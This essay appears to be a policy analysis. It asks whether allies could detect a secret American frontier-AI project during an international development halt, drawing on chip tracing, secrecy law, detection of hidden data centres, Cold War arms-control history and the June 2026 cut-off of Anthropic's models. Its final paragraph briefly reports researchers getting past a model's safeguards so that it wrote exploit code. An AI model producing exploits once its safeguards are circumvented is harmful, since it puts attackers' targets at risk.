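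Koopmanschap and Barten examined how many chips can be traced through public sources. Epoch AI had matched 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that owned them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million were in China and the rest belonged to smaller firms and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That is ten times the number in the example, though nothing suggests that they are in one place or that a government has them.

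Chips have disappeared on this scale before. Epoch AI estimated that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, despite American export controls. But the smuggling left evidence in trade data. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

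That method could work on the United States as well. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced AI chips, and three companies, two of them South Korean, make the fast memory that goes with them. Foreign suppliers therefore have their own records of much of what American chip companies have received, and Washington cannot alter them. These records are less useful for tracking what happens after delivery. If Nvidia sold chips to an American cloud company that passed some of them to an intelligence agency, the only records of the transfer would be in the United States.

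Counting the chips also gets harder the longer the parties wait. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the world stock has tripled in 2026, as it did in 2025, it now stands near 60 million H100-equivalents, and a 1% error would amount to 600,000 of them. The first declaration in a halt would therefore matter more than any later one. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that inspectors who track every new chip from the factory only have to search for hidden ones at the start.

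### What American law lets the government hide

American law provides for special access programmes, which are classified programmes with tighter limits on who may learn of them than an ordinary secret or top secret label imposes. Section 119 of Title 10 of the United States Code requires the secretary of defense to report on these programmes and their costs to the congressional defence committees every year. The secretary may not start a new one until 30 days after notifying those committees.

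The law also lets the secretary leave information out of these reports if including it would harm national security. In that case, only the chair and the senior minority member of each committee receive it. A similar law covers the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. A secret AI project could therefore be formally legal while nearly all of Congress knew nothing about it. Allies would have no right to be told, but several legislators from both parties would have to stay silent, and some of them might see a broken promise to Britain or Japan as a reason to speak.

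One legal obstacle to a secret project is President Obama's 2009 executive order on classification, which forbids officials to classify information in order to conceal violations of the law. How much it would help depends on whether Congress had made the halt binding in American law, and a president can replace the order. An ally might reasonably ask for an act of Congress that bans the work itself, so that a secret programme would be a crime under American law.

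Secrecy law would also deter anyone who wanted to warn an ally. American officials who find wrongdoing in a classified programme can take it to an inspector general or to certain members of Congress. If they told the German or Japanese government instead, they could go to prison.

The spending would be fairly easy to conceal. The US government publishes its total intelligence budget, which was over $100 billion in fiscal year 2024, but very little about what it buys. The $3 billion of chips in the example would be about 3% of that total. A company the size of OpenAI, which planned to spend around $50 billion on computing in 2026 according to Epoch AI, could also pay for the forbidden work itself if officials let it. The spending would then not appear in any government budget, open or classified.

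The government also has places to put the chips. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, runs a data centre in Utah that journalists described during its construction. The site can draw about 65 megawatts, enough for some 40,000 H100s. Its location is public, but very few people know what its computers do. The supercomputer El Capitan runs classified simulations of nuclear weapons on roughly 44,000 processors, each about as fast as an H100 at the arithmetic used in training. In theory it could finish the 5 × 10²⁶ run in 11 months, although the weapons scientists who use it would notice. Neither facility was built to train frontier models, and the comparison shows only that the government already operates secret computing on the right scale.

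In 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with leading AI companies to deploy their systems on classified networks (cited in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, 2026). That work could lawfully continue under MIRI's draft, so the United States would enter a halt with contracts, secure rooms and engineers with security clearances that a secret project could also use.

### What would give a large site away

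An ally's best protection is that larger sites are harder to hide. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and must remove the same amount of heat. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that this takes cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place beside a building of only about 2,000 square metres. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and at 100, the whole facility fits into a 12-metre container.

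Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test of software that looks for data centres in satellite images. It recognised every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. They warn that their threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also think a state that tried to hide a site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents might succeed, although the larger one would be difficult to hide.

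Electricity use is harder to disguise than a building. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, before most of the cooling. The utility company and the people who built the power lines would know about a customer that size. Parshall asked where even a 30-megawatt site could be hidden behind the meter of a larger electricity user. If the hidden load had to stay below a fifth of the host's, only about fifty industrial sites in the United States would be large enough, all in well-documented industries. Under the same limit, a 160-megawatt site would need a host that used 800 megawatts.

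Parshall's calculation leaves out power generated off the public grid and known data centres, and both omissions matter more when the cheat is a government. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, so a navy would know how to power a secret data centre. Parshall treats known data centres as declared and therefore open to some kind of inspection.

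Known data centres may be the easiest place for the United States to cheat. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world, is due to reach about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. The fast project in the example would use one in 14 of the chips there. Satellite images would show only the large data centre that allies already knew about, and the power bill would look normal. An ally could then detect the project only by checking from inside what the chips were doing.

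A cheat could also divide the work among many small sites, though this would help a small project much more than a large one. Engineers have found ways to train one model on separate groups of chips that exchange updates only occasionally. Each small site is hard to spot, but a large project would need many of them. At 16 chips per site, 100,000 chips would fill 6,250 sites. Suppose each site had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being discovered in a year, independently of the others. The chance that all of them escaped notice that year would be 0.999 raised to the power of 6,250, or about 0.2%. A project with 1,000 chips would need 63 sites, and the chance that all of them escaped notice would be about 94%.

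Utilities do find loads this small when they look for them. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates that there were about 4,000 sites at the peak, each using 20 to 40 kilowatts, about the same as 16 H100s with cooling. The utility compared the power it sent into each part of the grid with the power its meters recorded, and cut the theft by more than 80%. But that utility was losing money to the growers. An American utility with a secret government contract would have no reason to search and might have orders not to.

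Besides chips, a data centre needs transformers, cooling plant, network switches and backup generators, often from specialised companies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) suggests that these suppliers' public statements and private records could help reveal a hidden site, but warns that inspectors would struggle to find a well-hidden data centre whose operators were careful. Supplier records would be most useful for finding a site built after the halt, because the orders for an earlier one would be years old and mixed up with those for hundreds of lawful projects.

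### The people who would know

A secret project would need scientists, and frontier AI draws its scientists from all over the world. Top secret clearance normally requires American citizenship, so the project would have to exclude many of the best people at American companies or make exceptions for them. Those excluded might notice that colleagues had stopped publishing, changed jobs without explanation or become vague about their work. AI researchers also change employers often and know one another well, and some of the project's scientists would have former colleagues working in London, Toronto or Tokyo.

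AI is weakening this protection. If models do most of the programming and run most of the experiments, a project that once took a thousand engineers might take a few dozen, and a smaller group keeps a secret better. Nobody knows how far this has gone, and METR was uncertain even after studying Anthropic from inside. An ally that based its confidence on the size of the workforce would have to revise that confidence as the models improved. The project would still need construction workers, technicians and security guards, but most of them would not need to know what the chips were for.

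The American record on keeping large secrets is mixed. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak and stayed out of the newspapers until the bombing of Hiroshima, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team, passed the design of the bomb to Soviet intelligence. The F-117 stealth aircraft first flew in 1981, and the Pentagon did not acknowledge it until 1988. The National Security Agency began monitoring some Americans' communications without warrants in 2001, and the *New York Times* revealed this in 2005, after holding the story for about a year.

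These three cases are famous ones, not a representative sample, since nobody can count the secrets that never came out, but they suggest how long a leak can take. In two of them, the public learned about the programme at least four years after it began, while the large training run in the example takes between five months and two years. A newspaper might well expose a secret American project eventually, but the model could be finished by then.

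Foreign spies might discover a hidden American project before allied governments do. Harris and Harris (2025) spent a year investigating the security of American AI for the consultancy Gladstone AI. Their report, *America's Superintelligence Project*, concluded that today's top AI data centres are vulnerable to sabotage and model theft, and that even the most advanced ones under construction probably have the same weaknesses (TIME, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*). If they are right, China could find the project first. It might publish the evidence, or keep quiet and start its own project. If it published, allied governments would have to decide whether to believe Chinese evidence against the United States.

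An agreement could encourage insiders to come forward. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes anonymous channels for reporting secret AI projects and points to a programme at the American financial regulator that pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects. The programme has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The paper also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. This would be awkward for an ally such as Britain or Canada, which would be promising to shelter Americans from American courts. But if Washington accepted the offer in advance as part of the halt, that would be some evidence that it did not expect to have a secret project to hide.

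### How likely would allies be to find it?

Published estimates mostly describe a government searching its own territory. Parshall calculates how many places inspectors would have to visit for a 95% chance of finding at least one site in a network hidden behind other users' electricity meters. In many scenarios, the number is of the same order as the roughly 30,000 visits America's workplace safety agency makes each year. A government that wants to find the sites could afford that. But the calculation assumes that the cheat is a private group, and that inspectors have detailed electricity data for the whole country and may enter the buildings. When the United States is the suspect, it controls access to both the data and the buildings.

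*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains the AI Futures Project's plan for the United States and China, which distrust each other, to develop AI slowly and under joint supervision. The group thinks the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips, because most are in very large data centres and sellers' records lead to most of the others. This estimate is more optimistic than Koopmanschap and Barten's rough million missing chips, which would be about 5% of the stock, but the plan relies on records and inspections that only governments could demand. Even so, the untraced 1.5% of 20 million chips would be 300,000, three times as many as the fast project in the example needs.

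The group is not very worried by those missing chips. It calculates that a state secretly training AI on 1.5% of the world's computing power would progress so slowly that it would need more than ten years to reach a decisive advantage. That estimate needs adjusting for a halt. Under Plan A, the supervised companies keep improving their models with the other 98.5% of the chips, so a secret project has to overtake rivals that are also advancing. In a halt the others stop improving, and even a slow project gains on them every month. An ally should therefore worry more about 300,000 missing chips in a halt than Plan A suggests.

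An ally would also have fewer ways to search than these estimates assume. Koopmanschap and Barten sort detection methods by what they require. Satellites need no one's permission, while aircraft need access to American airspace and electricity monitoring needs help from American utilities. But many of the best commercial satellite images come from American companies that the US government licenses and can restrict, though France, Germany and Japan have their own imaging satellites. Allies could also spy on the United States, but several rely on American intelligence and would risk losing it if caught.

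The loss of access matters because detection methods work best in combination. Suppose that satellites, electricity records, supplier records and insiders would each reveal a certain site half the time, independently of the others. All four would miss it only one time in 16. If Washington withheld the electricity records and American suppliers' records, an ally would have only satellites and insiders, and would miss the site one time in four. These figures are invented, and in practice the methods would not be independent, because a government that had decided to cheat would try to evade all of them at once.

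Without much American help, allies could be somewhat confident that the United States had not secretly built a large new AI site. But they would have almost no evidence of their own about small projects or forbidden work inside a known data centre. MIRI's draft agreement forbids both, so an ally that wanted assurance about the whole agreement would have to rely on Washington for most of it.

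## Has the United States kept earlier promises of restraint and sharing?

An ally that must rely on Washington for most of its assurance will want to know whether Washington has kept similar promises. The closest precedents concern nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The United States has destroyed large stocks of weapons as promised, and nobody has shown that it kept a large forbidden programme going in secret. But it stopped sharing atomic secrets with Britain after promising to continue. A CIA chemist also kept a poison that the president had ordered destroyed, and officials twice decided in private that work near the limits of a ban was allowed.

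### The atomic partnership with Britain

In the *Quebec Agreement* of August 1943, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed to combine their countries' work on the atomic bomb. The agreement says that building large plants on both sides of the Atlantic would waste wartime resources, so most of the expense had fallen on the United States. Neither country would use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. Arneson's later State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, quotes the terms for sharing knowledge. Researchers working on the same problems would have "full and effective interchange of information and ideas", while information about building and running large plants would need case-by-case arrangements.

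That agreement was meant to finish the bomb during the war. In September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, the two leaders signed a memorandum agreeing to continue full collaboration for military and commercial purposes after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement".

Very few people knew about either promise. After Roosevelt died in April 1945, the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy of the Hyde Park memorandum and had to ask the British for one. In *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, Churchill enclosed a photograph of the document, which a trusted officer had brought by air. Churchill later told the House of Commons that secrecy had ruled out ratifying the Quebec Agreement in either country, according to Hansard (1954). Even the British War Cabinet had learned only that some agreement existed. Congress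 did not find out until 1947, according to the International Churchill Society (2013).

By then Congress had made it illegal to keep the promise. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, known as the McMahon Act, barred the United States from exchanging information on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Passing on data about making atomic weapons with intent to help any foreign country, including Britain, carried a sentence of up to 20 years in prison. The Act made exceptions for treaties that the Senate had approved and for agreements that Congress approved after the Act, but the late president's secret promise was neither.

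Churchill made the Quebec Agreement public in April 1954 and said that McMahon, on seeing it, had told him there would have been no such Act if the senators had known about it. Churchill was recounting a private talk at the British embassy in Washington on 8 January 1952 (Hansard), and McMahon had since died. But Churchill also quoted a public statement in which McMahon confirmed that his committee had not known the nature of the wartime agreements when it wrote the law. Clement Attlee, prime minister in 1946, replied that the American government had been responsible for informing the senators (Hansard).

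The Truman administration had its own reasons for limiting its atomic exchange with Britain, and was doing so before Congress ended it. In November 1945 Truman, Attlee and the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy. Britain then announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium, and American officials doubted that they should help put such reactors in a country so exposed to attack. Truman told Attlee that the phrase covered only basic scientific information and that he had never meant to promise designs for plants. Attlee asked King to take a strong position on the memorandum, but King declined, according to the State Department (1946).

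Britain's position got worse before it improved. In November 1947 Robert Lovett, the under secretary of state, told two leading senators that he wanted to scrap the clause giving Britain a say over use of the bomb and to move most of Britain's uranium stock to Canada. According to Forrestal's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Lovett admitted that American "nonconformance" on sharing information had annoyed the British. One of the senators, Arthur Vandenberg, said he would propose conditions on long-term aid to Britain if Lovett's aims were not met. In January 1948 a new arrangement replaced the Quebec Agreement and allowed exchange in nine areas, as far as each country's laws permitted. At least Congress now knew what the executive was promising, since Lovett told its atomic energy committee, in *Mr. Lovett's remarks to JCCAE*, that the American position had been settled with the members' knowledge,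 "as was not formerly the case".

Congress relaxed the ban slightly in *Public Law 235* (1951). Meanwhile, Britain built its own atomic bomb and tested it in 1952, then tested hydrogen bombs in 1957. Broad exchange of weapons information resumed only in 1958. In the preamble to the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy for mutual defense purposes* (1959), the two governments note that both have made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. Each shares only what it judges will help its own defence without unreasonable risk. The partnership has lasted since then, and IPFM's *US-UK Mutual Defense Agreement (2024)* (2024), a compilation by a panel of experts on nuclear materials, includes amendments up to July 2024.

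Britain regained its nuclear partnership with the United States after proving that it could build bombs alone. An ally that closed its AI laboratories in return for access to American models would have no similar way to regain that access if it were cut off. The American model restrictions of June 2026 have made this risk more concrete.

At a White House meeting in September 1959, President Eisenhower recalled how the United States had broken faith with the British "after we got what they had to offer", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*. He was arguing that the Dutch should be treated better than the British had been. In December 1957 American officials had told NATO allies that they would seek a law allowing cooperation on nuclear submarines. Congress passed the law, and the Netherlands applied and met every requirement. But the Atomic Energy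 Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, did not want to extend this cooperation beyond Britain and Canada. Douglas Dillon of the State Department admitted that the government had stalled. Eisenhower sided with the Dutch, but the Netherlands never got a nuclear submarine.

### Nuclear experiments during the test moratorium

At the same meeting, Eisenhower and his advisers discussed how to carry out small nuclear experiments without seeming to break another promise. The United States had suspended nuclear weapons tests on 31 October 1958, and the Soviet Union had joined after two more tests in November. The suspension was voluntary, and the two countries had not agreed on what counted as a test.

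In June 1959 designers at the Los Alamos laboratory reported that some new nuclear weapons might not be safe. A nuclear weapon uses ordinary high explosive to squeeze its uranium or plutonium until a chain reaction starts, and the designers feared that an accident that set off the explosive at a single point might cause a nuclear explosion. According to the laboratory's own account, *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987), the warning put four weapon systems in doubt, all in service since 1958. The military halted some production and tightened its handling rules. A redesign seemed to require the nuclear tests that the United States had just given up.

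Los Alamos proposed to get round the problem by setting off the high explosive around far too little uranium or plutonium for a nuclear explosion. Its scientists would begin with so little that no nuclear reaction could occur, then add more in small steps until they detected the beginnings of a chain reaction. They could use the results to calculate how the complete weapon would behave in an accident.

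Much of the September meeting was about what to call this work. Dillon saw no problem if the government could "make it stick" that these were experiments rather than tests. He warned that the name "safety tests" would alarm people around the world, and that the British public might react badly to learning that Americans worried about the safety of their own weapons. Eisenhower wanted officials to avoid the words "weapons" and "tests" and saw no need for a public statement. He also preferred Los Alamos to the Nevada test site, where the firings would have looked more like weapons tests, despite a remote chance that plutonium would reach the water table at Los Alamos. According to the meeting's record, nobody suggested telling the British government.

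This care over words does not prove that the officials thought the experiments were forbidden. George Kistiakowsky, the president's science adviser, considered the distinction honest as long as the scientists designed the experiments so that no explosion was possible. The laboratory's director, Norris Bradbury, insisted that his staff must be confident that the work was honest and that the president fully understood it. Dillon also pointed out that no experiment with a nuclear release would take place before the end of 1959, when the United States' public promise not to test ran out. On 29 December Eisenhower announced that the suspension would continue, but that the country would carry on weapons research and "laboratory-type experiments". The first experiment took place on 12 January 1960. A careful reader of the announcement could have guessed that such experiments were coming, but not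 that they would involve plutonium and a chain reaction.

Los Alamos carried out 35 of these experiments before the moratorium ended in September 1961, and the Livermore laboratory carried out a smaller number in Nevada. Officials had told Eisenhower that no nuclear yield would exceed the energy of one pound of high explosive. The largest yield at Los Alamos was equivalent to four-tenths of a pound, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 80 million times as much energy. When an American bomber crashed near Palomares, Spain, in 1966, high explosive detonated in a weapon that Los Alamos had modified because of the experiments. Thorn and Westervelt write that a significant nuclear explosion would have been more than a thousand times as likely without the change.

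Hardly anyone outside Los Alamos noticed the programme until Kistiakowsky described it in a memoir in 1976, and the laboratory published its account only in 1987. Thorn and Westervelt were defending their own institution, but others made a similar distinction between such experiments and bomb tests. Herbert Scoville, a well-informed opponent of nuclear testing, agreed after reading the memoir that these had not been bomb tests, though he wrongly believed that they had produced no nuclear yield. The Soviet Union's official list of its tests leaves out most experiments below one ton of explosive equivalent, according to the *General Summary of the Soviet Underground Nuclear Test (UNT) program*.

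An ally would find what happened next more troubling. In the late 1970s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated over a complete test ban, and American officials argued among themselves about which experiments the ban would still allow. They settled on a limit of 100 pounds, a hundred times the ceiling Eisenhower had approved. The experience of 1960 and 1961 shaped much of this debate, but most of the officials involved had never heard of it.

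Britain had some influence over American testing. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*, John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, complained that the British "exact a veto" on further tests despite all the information they had received. Eisenhower replied that the United States used all of Britain as a base and could not be too harsh. But an ally can object only to what it knows about, and the American government had decided not to announce the experiments at Los Alamos.

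### The poison that the CIA kept

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, limited American research to defence and ordered the destruction of existing stocks. In February 1970 he extended the ban to toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. He took both steps unilaterally, before any treaty required them. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons worldwide, opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in March 1975.

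The army destroyed its stocks, but the CIA kept some toxin. For years army scientists at Fort Detrick in Maryland had prepared poisons for the agency's secret operations. After Nixon's order, CIA chemist Nathan Gordon stored about 11 grams of shellfish toxin and a few milligrams of cobra venom in a CIA laboratory in Washington. The shellfish toxin weighed about as much as two teaspoons of sugar but was enough to kill thousands of people.

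Gordon told Frank Church's Senate committee in September 1975 that the toxin had been difficult and expensive to produce, and that he had not thought the president's order applied to the CIA's supply. Richard Helms, the agency's director in 1970, testified that he had ordered the poisons destroyed, but he had done so orally, and nobody had checked that his staff carried out the order. The stock came to light in 1975 only because Congress was investigating the intelligence agencies and a new director, William Colby, had told his officers to look for past abuses.

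The CIA had disobeyed the president, but the United States had probably not yet broken the treaty. The treaty gave its members nine months to destroy their stocks or put them to peaceful use, and that period had not ended when Gordon testified. But for five years American diplomats had been telling other governments, in good faith, that the United States had given up these weapons entirely, and the CIA's leaders apparently believed it too.

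### Biodefence work near the line

In the *New York Times* on 4 September 2001, Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad described three secret US projects. The CIA had built and tested copies of a small Soviet bomb designed to spread germs. A Pentagon agency had assembled a germ factory in Nevada from equipment anyone could buy and used it to make harmless bacteria similar to anthrax. The Pentagon's intelligence agency was planning to reproduce a strain of anthrax, modified by Russian scientists, that might defeat the American vaccine.

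The government said that all three projects were defensive and therefore legal. The convention forbids germs and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful or protective justification. A small amount of modified anthrax for testing a vaccine is fairly easy to defend under that wording, and the factory had made nothing dangerous. The copied bomb is harder to defend, because a separate clause bans weapons and equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict", with no exception for defensive research. Supporters argued that the Americans had designed their copy to study a threat, so its purpose was not hostile. Critics replied that the copy was still a germ bomb. American officials had argued over this among themselves before the story came out.

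The convention has no inspectorate, so no outside body could settle the matter. Members are expected to describe their biodefence programmes to one another every year, but the United States had left these projects out of its descriptions. In July 2001, weeks before the article appeared, it had also rejected a draft agreement that would have added declarations and visits to the convention.

The critics' best argument was that if American spies had found similar projects in Iran, with a secret germ factory and copied germ bombs, the United States would not have accepted Iran's word that they were for defence. America's allies had little evidence beyond its word. Even if they had read the official legal opinions, they could still have wondered what else those opinions had been used to approve.

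### Promises kept, and a much larger breach

The United States has also kept some large and expensive promises. It declared nearly 28,000 tonnes of chemical weapons under the Chemical Weapons Convention and finished destroying them on 7 July 2023, with international inspectors checking the work. It finished 16 years after the treaty's original deadline and 11 years after an extended one, but the delays were public and came largely from technical problems and disputes with local residents over safe methods. The army destroyed its biological weapons in the early 1970s without any foreign inspectors.

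These successes are limited evidence that the United States would keep an AI halt, because biological and chemical weapons had lost much of their military value. Nixon's advisers thought biological weapons added little for a country with nuclear arms, and much of the chemical stockpile was old and leaking. An AI halt would require the United States to stop developing a technology in which it leads the world and which many of its officials expect to decide the balance of power.

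The Soviet Union did far worse. It was one of the three states, with Britain and the United States, formally responsible for looking after the Biological Weapons Convention. Around the time it signed, it began expanding its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people and could make anthrax by the tonne. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed infected meat. American officials suspected the truth, but the outside world learned the size of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

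Mistrust of the United States seems to have helped keep the Soviet biological weapons programme going. Ken Alibek, one of its senior managers, wrote after moving to America that he and his colleagues had assumed Nixon's renunciation of such weapons was a trick. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he visited former American weapons sites and found nothing that looked like a working programme. The United States had mostly told the truth for two decades, but the Soviet Union had no way to check.

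The American cases look small beside this, and the institutions of an open society eventually exposed all of them. But the CIA's toxin stayed hidden for about five years, and the hydronuclear experiments at Los Alamos for about sixteen. In each case the information came from an American official, a Senate inquiry or American journalists, and no ally discovered any of it through its own checks. There may also be American violations that nobody has discovered.

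### Which of these failures could happen again in an AI halt?

Congress could override a president's promise about AI, as it overrode the promise to Britain when it passed the McMahon Act in 1946. The danger is greatest if a president makes the promise privately or without a vote. A treaty approved by the Senate would be safer, but Congress could still override it, because American courts follow a later act of Congress when it conflicts with an earlier treaty. An ally would see this coming, since Congress passes its laws in public. The McMahon Act was public too, but it hurt the British because they had put their scientists into an American project and had no plants of their own when the sharing stopped. A reversal by Congress therefore has little to do with secret continuation, but it matters a great deal to any ally that joins a halt in return for future American help.

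An agency that disobeys is a more direct threat, especially where the forbidden thing is small. The nearest equivalent of Gordon's toxin is a copy of an unreleased AI model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. Thirteen H100 chips have enough memory to hold it, fewer than the 16 that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored. If a halt required states to hand over or delete such models, a few officials who thought the order foolish could keep one and use it, and the president might sincerely assure allies that it was gone. They could not train a new frontier model so quietly, because of the chips and electricity it would need. The CIA case also suggests the simple precaution of putting the order in writing and having someone outside the agency confirm that its staff obeyed.

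The most likely failure in an AI halt is that the American government would read the limits narrowly and sincerely believe it was complying. It did this in 1960 and in the 1990s, under presidents of both parties, and each time it had a serious safety or defence reason. An AI halt would offer many such reasons. The Pentagon might want to build a forbidden model to learn what a Chinese one could do, much as the CIA copied the Soviet bomb. A laboratory might describe research on better training methods as safety testing. The numerical limits in MIRI's draft leave less room for this in large training runs. But the draft's ban on research has no numerical limit, so someone would have to decide which experiments make general models more capable, and an American lawyer would make that decision if the arguments stayed classified.

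A narrow reading could also do more harm in AI than it did in nuclear testing. Thorn and Westervelt write that hydronuclear experiments contribute "essentially nothing to the design of new boosted weapons", a more efficient kind then in development, because the important physics begins only at much higher yields. AI researchers, however, routinely test a training method on small models to predict how it will work on large ones. Thirty-five secret experiments below the reporting limit could therefore teach them a good deal about how to build the next frontier model. The work at Los Alamos also rebuilt some of the expertise the United States needed when it resumed nuclear testing in 1961, and a permitted programme of AI experiments would likewise keep a team ready to restart.

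## What did the cut-off of June 2026 show allies?

On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using two new models from Anthropic, and the company switched both off worldwide. The government lifted the order 18 days later. Allies learned that the US government could cut them off from frontier AI within hours and without asking them. The episode is much weaker evidence that the United States would secretly break a halt, because the government had not promised anyone these models and the cut-off was public.

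### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic announced the first Mythos model on 7 April. Because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, the company offered it only to selected organisations, through a scheme called Project Glasswing, to let them repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. The first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). On 2 June the company extended the scheme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. A *Financial Times* list of the countries, repeated in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, includes Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The European Union's cybersecurity agency was also about to get access, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead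 of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few Glasswing partners. The government's order to suspend access arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It covered every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

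Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had signed the order, relaxed it on 26 June. A second letter allowed a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) pointed out that all the organisations were American. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June, a third letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), withdrew the restrictions.

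| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public worldwide | A small number of trusted partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Approved American organisations |
| From 1 July | The public worldwide | Approved American organisations, with access for others under discussion |

By 1 July Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to a German power company or a Japanese bank. But it was still working out with the US government how to extend access to its foreign partners, so the government kept some control after its formal order ended.

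How much allied organisations lost is unclear. The partners who joined on 2 June were to get Mythos Preview, an earlier model, and Anthropic said the order affected only Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The new partners also had to meet security requirements first, so some may not have had access to any Mythos model ten days later. Axios nevertheless reported that the loss had stunted allies' cyber capabilities.

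OpenAI held back its new model, GPT-5.6, on the day of Lutnick's second letter. OpenAI announced that it was starting with "a small group of trusted partners" at the government's request and planned a general release within weeks. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) reported that two White House offices had raised concerns and that the administration would approve customers case by case. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, whereas Anthropic had disputed its order and had to obey.

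### A private letter under export law

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company in confidence that it now needs a licence to export something. The department can send one without publishing a rule or consulting anyone outside government. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

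According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited two legal grounds. One is a section of a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation meant to keep American goods and technology away from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick applied this regulation to foreigners everywhere, so the same licence requirement covered a hospital in Toronto.

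The order may have been unlawful. Users of Fable 5 receive answers but not the model's weights, and the Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in this way is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that existing law did not cover it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the department's best reply, that a rival could ask a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers, but finds that existing rules on software weigh against this argument. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The government withdrew the restrictions a week later, after they had taken effect but before a court could decide whether they were legal.

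In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other department had reviewed the order. He said such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which normally review licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). Allied governments deal mainly with the State Department, which had no veto over a decision that affected them all.

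### The security case

The government had good reason to worry about Mythos 5. Anthropic itself says the model finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. An attacker who obtained it could break into hospitals or power companies before anyone repaired the flaws it had found. According to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*, American officials were concerned that a group linked to China had already gained access to the model. If that was true, cutting off access first and sorting out the exceptions later was defensible.

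The case for restricting Fable 5 was weaker. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past its safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the experiment, every model it tested could write the same code, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's least powerful models. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but outsiders could use many of the same models and repeat the tests.

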